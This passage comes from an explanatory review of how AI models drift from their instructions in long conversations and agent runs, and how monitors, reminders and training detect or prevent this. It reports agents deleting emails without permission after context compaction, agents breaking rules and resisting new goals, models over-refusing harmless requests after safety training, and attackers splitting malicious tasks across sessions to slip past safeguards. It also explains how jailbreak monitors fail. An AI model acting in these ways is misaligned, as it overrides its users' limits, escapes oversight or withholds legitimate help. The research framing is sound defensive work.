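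In one comparison, a Claude model was asked for its favourite programming language. It chose Python after the real session, but after the filler it said it had no preferences. Among the models tested at all 12 points in that session, the largest average gap was 0.83, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of Nvidia's models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B showed essentially no drift. Because the session came from Claude Code, models from other companies may have been imitating Claude's manner.

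Claude Sonnet 5 had a small average gap of 0.165 across all 57 sessions. The gap was already there at the first of ten checkpoints and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had about the same effect, so reading real agent work of any kind seems to matter more than a gradual build-up. The gap is also uncertain, because the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. Differences between models are clearer. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01.

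Ding and colleagues also tested whether compaction resets the drift. In compaction, the program that runs the agent replaces most of a nearly full context with a summary, which the model usually writes. Over 169 compactions, the gap shrank by an average of 0.03. They count this as no meaningful change because it falls within a margin of 0.08 they had set beforehand. But that margin is about half the average gap, and the data are compatible with compaction removing almost half of the drift.

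How much the drift hurt performance depended on the task. Claude models that had read the real session more often added explanations when asked for only a single command. But when they continued the same coding job, the real history made their next tool call more accurate, probably because it contained useful details. Persona drift is therefore a poor sign of whether an agent is still doing its job.

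### What a summary leaves out

Compaction is more dangerous when the summary omits a rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on gpt-oss-120b that reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user told it not to act without permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

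The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The wording of the summaries may explain the remaining deletions, since at least one summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

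*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows that the model that writes a summary can affect whether rules are followed more than the model that acts on it. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, but broke it in 30% of runs after the context was compacted into a summary. In a smaller test, Chen had models act on each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summary and in 53% with DeepSeek-V4's. DeepSeek-V4 broke them in 93% of runs with its own summary and in 13% with GLM-5.1's.

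When Chen restored the missing rule to a summary, GLM-5.1's violations fell from 60% to zero. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern across five models, which failed in 87% of runs when the summary left out the constraints and in none when it kept them. So the models broke the rules because they could no longer read them, not because they had become less inclined to follow them.

The danger from compaction is mostly limited to rules that appear only in the text being compacted. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system prompt that the program left intact. Violations of a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, presumably because the models had already learned those norms in training.

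Stronger models also lose rules when their context is summarized. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two, because each new summary was based on an earlier one that was already missing some. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

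The same study examined 269 instructions from people's real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions describing what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its files what it is building, but the files may not record an instruction to leave something alone. Salle and colleagues did not show that losing the rules led to more cheating, and in their runs the cheating began before the first compaction.

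### Saved memory and handovers

Some products save notes about a user and add them to the context of later sessions, so text from one conversation can influence another weeks later. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines how notes about a user's personal habits affect later professional tasks. For example, a note that the user skims novels could lead the agent to choose a "quick" check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue.

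Dabas and colleagues found that notes about a relevant-sounding habit, such as impatience or thrift, worsened 38–83% of important settings, depending on the model, compared with having neither these notes nor neutral ones. Neutral notes worsened 5–12%. These are worst cases, because an automated process had refined the 105 scenarios to maximize drift in GPT-5.2. When the researchers swapped in notes from other scenarios with no shared wording, the effect fell by 15% in Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% in GPT-5.4.

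Memory software can make the problem worse when it shortens a note. For example, it may change "Skims novels in the evening" to "prefers quick options", which looks like an instruction for every task.

A handover from one agent to another can weaken a rule in a similar way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent correctly found that a document needed security approval before anyone could send it. The handover note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent asked to send the document. When the note left it unclear who had to resolve such a problem, the next agent chose a forbidden action in 61% of cases, compared with none when the note stated the original requirement in full.

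Those rates don't show how often this happens in real companies. The researchers designed the handovers to test particular ways of weakening a requirement, and told the receiving agent to trust the note and not to treat caveats as reasons to stop.

*EAIR* (2026) follows a similar failure through a simulated sales process. A manager gave a hedged answer, and the first summary left out the hedge. An agent that had earlier noticed the missing approval later sent a false claim that depended on that approval. When the agents were required to consult the approver, they did so in 29 of 30 runs, but seven runs still ended with a false message, partly because nobody had corrected the documents already written.

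### When an agent should change course

An agent that never drifts can still behave badly if its goal is bad. In the emergency room simulation, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, and the pressure came from messages and from deaths among critical patients, who had a 20% chance of dying at each step. A drift score of zero meant that the agent kept ranking patients by insurance. One of the rules in Saebo and colleagues' tests required agents to write passwords directly into the code, which many engineers would want an agent to object to.

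*Inherited Goal Drift* raises the further worry that agents that resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction. Drift currently limits what an agent with a hidden harmful aim could do, because the agent would have to keep to that aim throughout a long task. Training agents not to drift would remove that limit.

An agent can hold its goal under pressure and still accept a new one. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off kept pursuing their old goal after the system prompt changed, apparently because their past behaviour influenced them more than the new instruction did. Past behaviour can thus cause both drift and resistance to correction. GPT-5.1 avoided both failures, but it also kept maximising profit in every run after a user told it to cut emissions, which is the right response only if the user has no authority to change the goal.

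## Detecting a shift that no single message shows

An operator who can't rely on a model to keep to its task can add a monitor, a separate program that reads the conversation and either stops it or raises an alarm. The simplest monitors check one message at a time. This works when a single message contains the harm, but in many derailments no single message does.

### Why checking each message isn't enough

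Suppose the odds that a conversation is an attack start at 1 to 1,000 and double with each message, as in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule. A monitor that carries its estimate forward reaches even odds after ten messages, while a filter that starts over with each message never gets past 2 to 1,000. Lowering the filter's threshold wouldn't help much, because nearly all the alarms would be false. Messages like these are half as common in ordinary conversations as in attacks, but there are far more ordinary conversations.

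In their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues distinguish three observation scopes, which are the amounts of text a monitor can read together. The table applies them to the mathematics tutor.

| Observation scope | What the monitor reads | What it could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | One message or reply | The finished solution at turn eight, if it knows the homework problem |
| Session | The whole conversation | The equation, the worked example and the last line adding up to the answer |
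| Linked sessions | Several conversations by the same student | The equation in one chat and the factoring in another |

By this account, a monitor needs to see the whole session to detect gradual escalation, and linked sessions to detect a task that the attacker has split between conversations. It can update its estimate as each message arrives, so it doesn't have to wait for the session to end. But a wider scope is not always enough. In the tests by Muttineni and colleagues, checking the whole session did nothing to stop tutors from leaking answers through "practice" problems.

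### Tasks split between sessions

Criminals do split tasks in this way. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, examines logs of the prompts that attackers gave to AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Talos found that attackers divided risky work between sessions and files so that the model never received the whole plan. One toolkit, Hephaestus, ran break-ins unattended by splitting the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

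*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report on the August findings, put task splitting in its headline. But Talos doesn't count how often splitting occurred, and it lists simple, unverified claims to own the target system among the most common methods. The logs show that splitting happens and can work, but they come only from attackers who left them where Talos could find them, so they don't show how common it is.

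In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) divided two harmful tasks into steps and gave the steps to nine models in one message, over one conversation, or in a new session for each step. The models supplied at least half of what the task required in 18.7% of runs with one message, 26% with one conversation, and 37.4% with separate sessions. Spreading out the steps made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Two tasks are too few to give a general rate.

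The proposed detector, Magnet, checks each session against a list of parts that experts have written for each kind of harm, and records which ones the user obtained. For the garden problem, the list might be the equation, the factoring method, the two numbers, and their signs. A session that gave away the equation would be recorded as 1000, one that taught the method as 0100, and one that revealed the signs as 0001. Magnet combines the sessions by keeping every 1, which gives 1101, or three of the four parts. It raises an alarm when a user has collected a set share of the parts.

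Harmless sessions add nothing to the record, so they can't hide the relevant ones. But Magnet never removes anything from it, so the record of someone who builds websites for a living could slowly come to include most of the parts of a phishing kit, such as a login page and code for sending email. The method also misses any harm that the experts didn't list.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

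To detect a shift within one session, a developer can train a classifier on complete conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the security company Zscaler. It takes the latest 24 turns, each cut to 256 tokens. One network converts each message into a summary of 768 numbers. A second network compares the summaries, uses individual words where useful, and outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

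The two stages save computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so 24 messages of 256 tokens each need about 38 million comparisons per layer when processed as one text, but only 1.6 million when processed separately.

Hu and colleagues tested the classifier on 14,038 conversations, 42% of them attacks. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the second network with a plain average of the summaries, the classifier caught only 75.6%, so its detection rate depends heavily on how it combines the messages.

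The length limits are an obvious weakness. In a conversation of 100 turns, the classifier processes only the last 24, and it misses the end of any long message. Ding and colleagues studied a coding session with 1,242 user messages, and the classifier would cover almost none of it. The training and test sets also contained similar kinds of attack, some of them synthetic, so the classifier may do worse on a new kind.

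Giving more history to an existing classifier can make it worse. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, tested a small version of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier conversation. They set the threshold so that the classifier stopped 5% of harmless conversations. On four sets of synthetic conversations, 22–48% of attacks got through without the history and 43–73% with it. On two sets with human-written attacks, the history made little difference. A possible reason is that such classifiers ignore the order of turns even when they receive the full history (*SpecGuard*, 2026).

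Conf-Guard itself is a method for choosing the alarm threshold. It updates a score at every turn and stops the conversation when the score crosses the threshold, which it sets using known attacks. To stop 90% of future attacks before the user reads a harmful reply, the threshold must stop a share of the n known attacks equal to at least

0.9 × (n + 1) / n

With 60 known attacks, this means 55 instead of 54, a small allowance for the limited sample. The mathematical guarantee holds, on average, if new attacks come from the same mix as the known ones. When the researchers tested attack strategies missing from the known set, the method still reached its target in most cases but not all. The guarantee covers only missed attacks, not false alarms, so a monitor that stopped every conversation would satisfy it.

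An alarm can be correct and still come too late. In one log that Talos read, a model objected to an attacker's requests only after supplying a basic working tool. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore scored monitors on when they first raised an alarm. In one simulated run, an agent committed to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mailed out the stolen data at message 68. An alarm counted as timely only if it came between those two messages.

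Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful split tasks from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But all the monitors were poor at placing their first alarm within the right stretch of a split task. A test that recorded only whether an alarm occurred would have missed this.

### Distance from the original task

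A monitor can also measure how far a conversation has moved from what the operator intended, without examples of attacks. Dongre and colleagues used one such measure, the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model that has access to the original goal. A monitor based on this measure would need a reference model that doesn't drift itself and an alarm threshold that allows for differences in the two models' writing styles.

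In Conf-Guard, Zhang and colleagues use a measure that needs less computation. A program converts a message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then averages the message's distances from the five nearest messages in a collection of ordinary ones. Combining this average with a classifier's score generally produced fewer false alarms than using the classifier alone.

This measures distance from ordinary messages, not from an assigned task. An operator could fill the collection with on-task messages instead, but the measure would probably still have missed the tutor's shift. Every message was about the homework, and worked examples are common in good tutoring, so the distance would have stayed small while the tutor gave the answer away. A student's question about when the library closes would have increased the distance more. This kind of measure is better at detecting a change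 of subject than a change in what the model will do.

### Whether a signal inside the model survives a conversation

An operator with access to the model's weights can also monitor its internal numbers. Possible signals include the harmfulness directions described earlier and the gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the model's output.

GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, adds a compliant opening such as "Sure" after the prompt. It then computes how small changes to the weights would affect the probability of that opening, without actually changing them. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, at least for the weights most involved in safety. The score is

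score = cos(gradient for this prompt, average gradient for known harmful prompts)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) used a sliding window to adapt GradSafe to conversations. They dropped the model's replies, scored each run of one, two, three or more consecutive user messages, and kept the highest score. For comparison, they joined all the user messages and scored them once. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with 537 human-written attack conversations and 2,000 ordinary conversations of similar length from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. They then tried automated Crescendo attacks and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

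| User messages scored together | Human attacks, AUROC | Human attacks caught at 10% false alarms | Crescendo attacks, AUROC | Human attacks with Qwen, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 51% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.79 | 42% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 40% | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.74 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the detector worked best when it scored each message alone and worst when it scored the full history, even though all the attacks were multi-turn. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to gradient dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the harmful direction.

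Suppose the harmful direction is (1, 0) and gradients add up when messages are joined. A risky message with gradient (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with that direction. Joining it to two harmless messages, each with gradient (0, 2), gives (3, 5) and a cosine of only 0.51. A window containing only the risky message would still give 0.95.

Dilution fits the results on long conversations. With seven or more user messages, single-message scoring reached an AUROC of 0.86, while scoring the full history reached only 0.74. The researchers also tried several ways of subtracting the harmless text's contribution, which should have helped if that text were only adding noise, but all of them made the detector worse. The harmless and harmful parts of the gradient seem to overlap too much to separate by subtraction.

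The detector hardly worked on Qwen, so the Qwen results are weak evidence about which window is best. At a 10% false alarm rate, where guessing would catch 10% of attacks, the detector caught 9.7% using the full history and 14.5% using single messages. Sheta and colleagues point out that the order reversed on Qwen, with the full history scoring highest, but this holds for AUROC, not for the share of attacks caught at that false alarm rate.

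The detector's most serious failure was on Crescendo. The table covers only the 149 of 200 attempts against Llama that succeeded. The AUROC was well below 0.5, which means the detector usually scored these attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages were polite and formal, and the harmful material was mostly in the model's replies, which the detector was not given. Llama Guard 3, also run without the replies, did even worse, with an AUROC between 0.14 and 0.19, although Meta designed it to check replies as well as prompts.

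Attackers who know about a detector can also try to evade it, so its results on existing attacks probably overstate how well it would work against them.

The choice of ordinary conversations mattered as much as that of attacks. The researchers had first used 183 short, harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, about subjects such as cooking and travel. The three-message window distinguished attacks from these conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. The best threshold from that test flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations but 91% of the real ones. Real users role-play, argue and ask about sensitive subjects, and many of their conversations resemble attacks.

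### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary conversations.

attacks caught = 100 × 0.90 = 90

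false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The detector raises about 111 false alarms for each attack it catches, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. To raise only one false alarm per attack caught, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, but it shows why figures from balanced tests can mislead. In the test by Hu and colleagues, about 96% of the flagged conversations were attacks, because attacks made up 42% of the test set. With the same error rates and 1 attack in 10,000, the classifier would raise about 304 false alarms for each attack it caught. The single-message gradient detector, at the setting in the table, would raise nearly 2,000.

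A second check can remove many false alarms. Isak and Dressman describe Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a small model checks each new message along with the earlier conversation and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the two together would catch 81 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. In practice, their mistakes would overlap, since a nurse's questions about overdoses could easily mislead both. The operator's response to an alarm also matters, because ending a conversation is worse for an innocent user than a silent review.

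### Judges and simulated attackers go wrong too

Researchers often create test conversations by having one model attack another while a third judges the replies. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) examined how the attacker and the judges can fail. A specially trained Llama model attacked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Those three target models also judged every reply on a scale from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

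The judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2. They agreed on all four successful attacks, three of which came in the first round. These results are more reassuring about judges than the wide disagreement that Wan and colleagues found, but they include only four successes. Each judge also scored its own model's replies, and the study was too small to tell whether this introduced a bias.

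The attacker was less reliable because it underwent contextual derailment itself. In preliminary runs of 30 rounds, it began to abandon its objective after about 15 rounds and to copy the other model's friendly tone. By the last ten rounds, it was sending messages such as "Thank you for your thoughtful insights".

Attacker drift can make the tested model look safer than it is. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the main experiment to ten rounds and told the attacker to stay on its objective. When no attack succeeded, the replies settled into refusals in later rounds, which Owiredu-Ashley interprets as the models hardening against a persistent attacker. A weakening attacker could have produced the same pattern. The attacker also refused to write an attack in three rounds against Gemini, so some of Gemini's apparent resistance came from rounds with no attack.

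Drift of this kind could also distort a test of detectors. A conversation labelled as an attack might contain no attack after the first few messages, and a detector that correctly ignored it would be marked wrong. Conversations labelled as ordinary can also contain attacks. When Sheta and colleagues checked their WildChat sample by hand, they found jailbreak attempts in some conversations and left them in as examples of real traffic, so some of the detections counted as false alarms may have been correct.

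## Keeping a model on task, and what it costs

A monitor can flag a shift, but the operator still has to decide how to respond, and ending the conversation is often the worst choice for the user. Developers and operators can instead try to prevent the shift by changing what the model reads, how they train it, or which of its drafts reach the user. Each of these can make the model less useful. People change the subject for good reasons, and a chatbot serves them badly if it sticks rigidly to its first task or treats every follow-up as an attempt to manipulate it.

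### When to remind a model, and of what

The simplest measure is to repeat the instructions, which puts them next to the latest message. Reminders at fixed turns reduced drift in Dongre and colleagues' tests. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* examines whether better timing or wording would make reminders more effective.

In 1,200 simulated conversations, a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The study used four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each conversation had 28 turns. After every four turns, judge models rated how strongly the latest messages showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

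The reminder was either the full description of the student or two sentences telling the model to remember that description. The model received it either after turns 8, 16 and 24, or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In another version, a monitor compared each symptom's current rating with its first rating and wrote a short instruction about what had changed.

| Reminder | Timing | Average total, first to last | Slowing of the decline after turn 8 |
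|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about what had changed | After drift | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model only when it drifted had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. It also took more reminders, with four or five in a typical conversation compared with three on the schedule. A trigger like this can act only after the model has drifted.

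The effect of each reminder was short-lived, probably in part because the program deleted the reminder from the context after the next reply. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the total rose by an average of 0.8 points over four-turn stretches with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 points over those without one. The steep early decline exaggerates this difference because it occurred in stretches without a reminder. Five scheduled reminders worked only slightly better than three.

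The 87% figure is less impressive than it looks, because over the whole conversation the total still fell by 7.7 points instead of 19.9, a decline about 61% smaller. The monitor also used the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated, so the model may simply have displayed the listed symptoms when prompted. The study did not measure whether the conversations still sounded natural. A real student wouldn't show every symptom every few messages, so a perfectly steady score isn't obviously the right goal.

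### Fresh starts and summaries

Starting a new conversation removes all the earlier text, including the model's own mistakes. In Laban and colleagues' tests, this helped GPT-4o more than having the user restate all the details in the old conversation. But someone has to know which details to carry over. An automatic summary can select them, but it may leave out a rule, as happened with the agent that deleted emails without permission.

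*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with simpler remedies on older open models. Each test conversation had 10, 25 or 50 exchanges of trivia questions and answers, with a rule in the first message, such as to answer in bullet points. The earlier replies all followed the rule except one, placed five exchanges before the end. When a reply broke the rule, a program applied one of several remedies. The table shows how often the final reply followed the rule after 50 exchanges.

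| Remedy | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 57.5% |
| Repeat the rule | 76.4% | 61.1% |
| Correct the faulty reply in the history | 40.0% | 61.4% |
| Replace the history with a summary, then repeat the rule | 79.3% | 58.9% |

Replacing the history with a summary worked best on the larger model, but that version also repeated the rule, and repeating the rule alone worked nearly as well. Discarding the history therefore seems to have added little. Correcting the faulty reply helped this model much less, even though every reply in the history then followed the rule.

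On Gemma 7B, summaries raised compliance with the security and alignment rules, most of which forbid certain words, from 67% to 75%, but lowered compliance with style rules from 47% to 41%. A summary removes good examples along with bad ones, and the smaller models relied heavily on examples. When all the earlier replies followed a rule, these models followed it about as well whether or not the conversation stated it.

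The trivia questions didn't depend on each other, so this test could not show the main drawback of a summary, which is that it can lose details that a later step needs. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, the real history made the model's next tool call more accurate.

Robinette and colleagues also tried to stop the instructions' share of attention from shrinking. They had the model compute attention to the instructions and to the rest of the context separately, then combined the results:

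output = 0.6 × result from the instructions + 0.4 × result from the rest

The instructions keep 60% of the weight however long the conversation gets. This raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance after 50 exchanges to 81%, the best result of any remedy, but lowered Gemma 7B's to 39%, mainly because the smaller model often stopped giving real answers. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most operators don't have.

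### Safety training on whole conversations

Training on single harmful prompts teaches a model to refuse an openly harmful request, but a gradual attack may never include one. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained two small models on whole conversations. It built on the earlier finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply opens compliantly, the model tends to continue that way, so an attacker only has to make a compliant opening the natural continuation of the conversation.

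Ma and colleagues put a decision in that position instead. Before each reply, the model writes a brief assessment of what the user wants, then either "comply" or "refuse", and only then the reply. Half of the training conversations were attacks of five kinds, including Crescendo, and half were ordinary chats of similar form and length. Training rewarded only the last reply in each conversation:

reward = 1 if the decision matches the conversation's label and a reply follows it, otherwise 0

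The researchers built every conversation from a request they knew to be harmful or harmless, so they knew each label in advance and the training needed no judge. Without the second condition, a model could have earned rewards by writing only "refuse".

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five test sets | 60% → 90% | 46% → 93% |
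| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38% → 59% | 22% → 75% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10% → 20% | 7% → 26% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30% → 54% | 16% → 57% |
| General ability, average of six tests | 66.3 → 66.8 | 65.0 → 64.6 |
| Quality of conversation, out of 10 | 6.2 → 5.9 | 6.1 → 7.4 |

Safety improved greatly, and general ability hardly changed. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which seems generous given that refusals of harmless requests doubled or nearly doubled on Llama and more than tripled on Qwen. Both refusal tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so most users would see such refusals much less often, though a nurse who asks about overdoses might see them every day.

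Most of the safety improvement came from the explicit decision. When Ma and colleagues removed it but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test set, and the Llama model did worse against human-written attacks than it had before any of this training. Apparently, a model that only assesses the user's intentions can still reason its way to complying.

All of these tests replayed fixed attacks. A Crescendo attacker who adapts to each refusal could do better, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

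### Why more refusals can look like more safety

*TRACE* (2026) notes that safety training often reduces general ability and causes needless refusals. In an extreme example from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training a model to refuse harmful political prompts reduced its unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests from 26% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 2% to 74%. A model that refuses nearly everything sensitive will score well on any test that contains only harmful requests.

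Better training data can reduce needless refusals. *Safety for Whom?* added harmful and harmless requests on the same subject, taken from either side of a narrow boundary. Needless refusals near that boundary fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful requests fell only from 92% to 88%. Ma and colleagues found that a larger share of ordinary chats in the training data reduced needless refusals only marginally. Harmless examples seem to help more when they closely resemble the harmful ones. For conversations, this would mean training on pairs that differ only in the message that reveals the user's aim.

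Resisting attacks and being helpful don't always conflict. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) trained models for conversations that include images. On a multi-turn test, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 49% to 28%, and the trained model was also the most helpful of those compared.

### Training a model to stay on topic

Most departures from a task aren't dangerous, so safety training does little about them. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, an early study from Nvidia, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) trained models directly to stay on topic. They used language models to write 1,080 conversations for assistants with narrow jobs in nine fields, such as banking and travel. They then inserted messages meant to divert the assistant, each followed by a polite refusal. For instance, a user who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence.

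The researchers tested the trained models in banking, which they had left out of the training data. Before this training, Nvidia's 43-billion-parameter model turned away 10% of diversions written by people; afterward, it turned away 75%. GPT-4 Turbo, without the training, turned away 53%. The trained model still accepted over 99% of on-topic messages. A second version, trained on conversations from a different language model, turned away 95% of the diversions but also about 3% of on-topic messages.

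This appears to have almost no drawbacks, but that may be because the test counts every refusal of an off-topic message as a success. In another of the study's examples, a user who has just booked a flight to Miami asks about the best beaches nearby, and the rules require the assistant to decline. A human travel agent would name a beach and return to the booking, which most travellers would prefer. Sreedhar and colleagues concede that such subtle shifts are hard to judge and "highly subjective".

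The test was also small, with diversions for only 20 conversations, and the models are old. But in 2025, Lei and colleagues still found that every model they tested was unreliable at refusing requests outside its assigned job.

### The same question after two different openings

An assistant should sometimes answer a question in one conversation and refuse the same question in another. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this with conversations about everyday photographs and text-only versions of the same scenes. Each conversation has three user messages, and in the context-switch pairs only the first differs. For example, with a photograph of people on a cliff, one user first says they want to cause a fall, while the other says they are checking the spot for a photo shoot. Both then ask which part of the rock is likely to crumble.

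A model that looks only at the latest message cannot tell these two users apart. In the escalation pairs, the first two messages are the same and the last one reveals the user's aim.

Each model read a conversation and chose the user's aim from four descriptions, two harmful and two harmless. Separately, it replied to the user. GPT-5-mini rated the replies from 1 to 5, for safety when the aim was harmful and for helpfulness when it was harmless. The table shows the context-switch results for five of the models.

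| Model | Harmful aim missed | Harmless aim misread | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 13% | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 24% | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 27% | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 14% | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24% | 10% | 2.87 | 3.65 |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed the fewest harmful aims but misread the most harmless ones, while Qwen3-VL-8B missed the most harmful aims and misread the fewest harmless ones. One would expect this trade-off if the models differed in how readily they infer harm. However, GPT-5.2 did well on both measures, so inferring harm more readily isn't the only way to be safe. Some misreadings also don't involve inferring harm, because a model could pick the wrong harmless description.

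Needless refusals count only as part of the helpfulness and safety scores, so these figures are not refusal rates. An unjustified refusal of a harmless request earns a 1 for helpfulness, and a blanket, unjustified refusal with no useful safety advice earns a 1 or 2 for safety. Liu and colleagues limited every reply to 128 new tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that write at length.

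Recognising a harmful aim doesn't guarantee a safe reply. GPT-4.1 identified 88% of the harmful aims but scored only 2.85 for safety. A common failure was to refuse the openly harmful first message and then answer the follow-ups in detail.

Gradual escalation made harmful aims harder to recognise, and the share that models missed rose to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5, 25% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the increase they share is more useful than their ranking.

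### Judging a draft without its history

An operator can also check each reply before the user sees it. If the checker reads the whole conversation, the same text that steered the model may steer the checker. A checker that reads only the reply avoids this problem.

There is some reason to expect this to work. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, the same reply looked more harmful when the model was given less of the conversation, and GPT-5.4 flagged most of the steered answers it was asked to judge.

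Cold evaluation, only a proposal so far, would apply the idea at every turn. A small model would score the safety of each draft without its context, and the system would compare that score with one made with the context. Suppose that, on a scale of 10 where higher means less safe, four replies score 1, 2, 4 and 7 without the context and 1, 1, 2 and 2 with it. The gap grows from 0 to 5, which suggests that the history is making the replies seem acceptable.

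The history may justify the reply, since a crime novel or a toxicology lesson would produce the same gap. The proposal therefore responds to a gap by calling in a more careful judge that reads the whole conversation, rather than by blocking the reply. An attacker could also try to keep every reply short and bland enough to look harmless by itself.

A judge that can't see the conversation history will also miss any harm that only the history reveals. For example, it could mistake an explanation of why rock crumbles for ordinary geology when earlier messages show that the user wants somebody to fall.

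Liu and colleagues tested a simple judge of this kind. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a reply, then judged whether that text alone contained harmful content, and a fixed refusal replaced any reply it flagged. In the escalation conversations, the safety score rose from 2.42 to 3.16 and helpfulness fell from 3.59 to 3.41. In the context-switch conversations, safety rose only from 2.87 to 3.16, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The smaller gain is consistent with the harm lying mostly in the opening message, but the safety score was also higher to begin with, so the comparison is only suggestive. The test did not track scores over time, so it provides little evidence about the full proposal.

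A fixed piece of text added to every user message did better. An automated search had chosen its wording in advance to encourage refusals of attacks while preserving useful answers. Safety rose to 3.74 in the escalation conversations and 4.05 in the context-switch ones, and helpfulness stayed about the same or improved slightly. But the model recognised 54% of the harmful aims in the context-switch conversations, down from 76%. The added text seems to have made the model's replies more careful without helping it understand the conversation.

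### What would have helped the tutor

The mathematics tutor, which was supposed to give only hints, shows how little these measures overlap.

| Measure | What it could do for the tutor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
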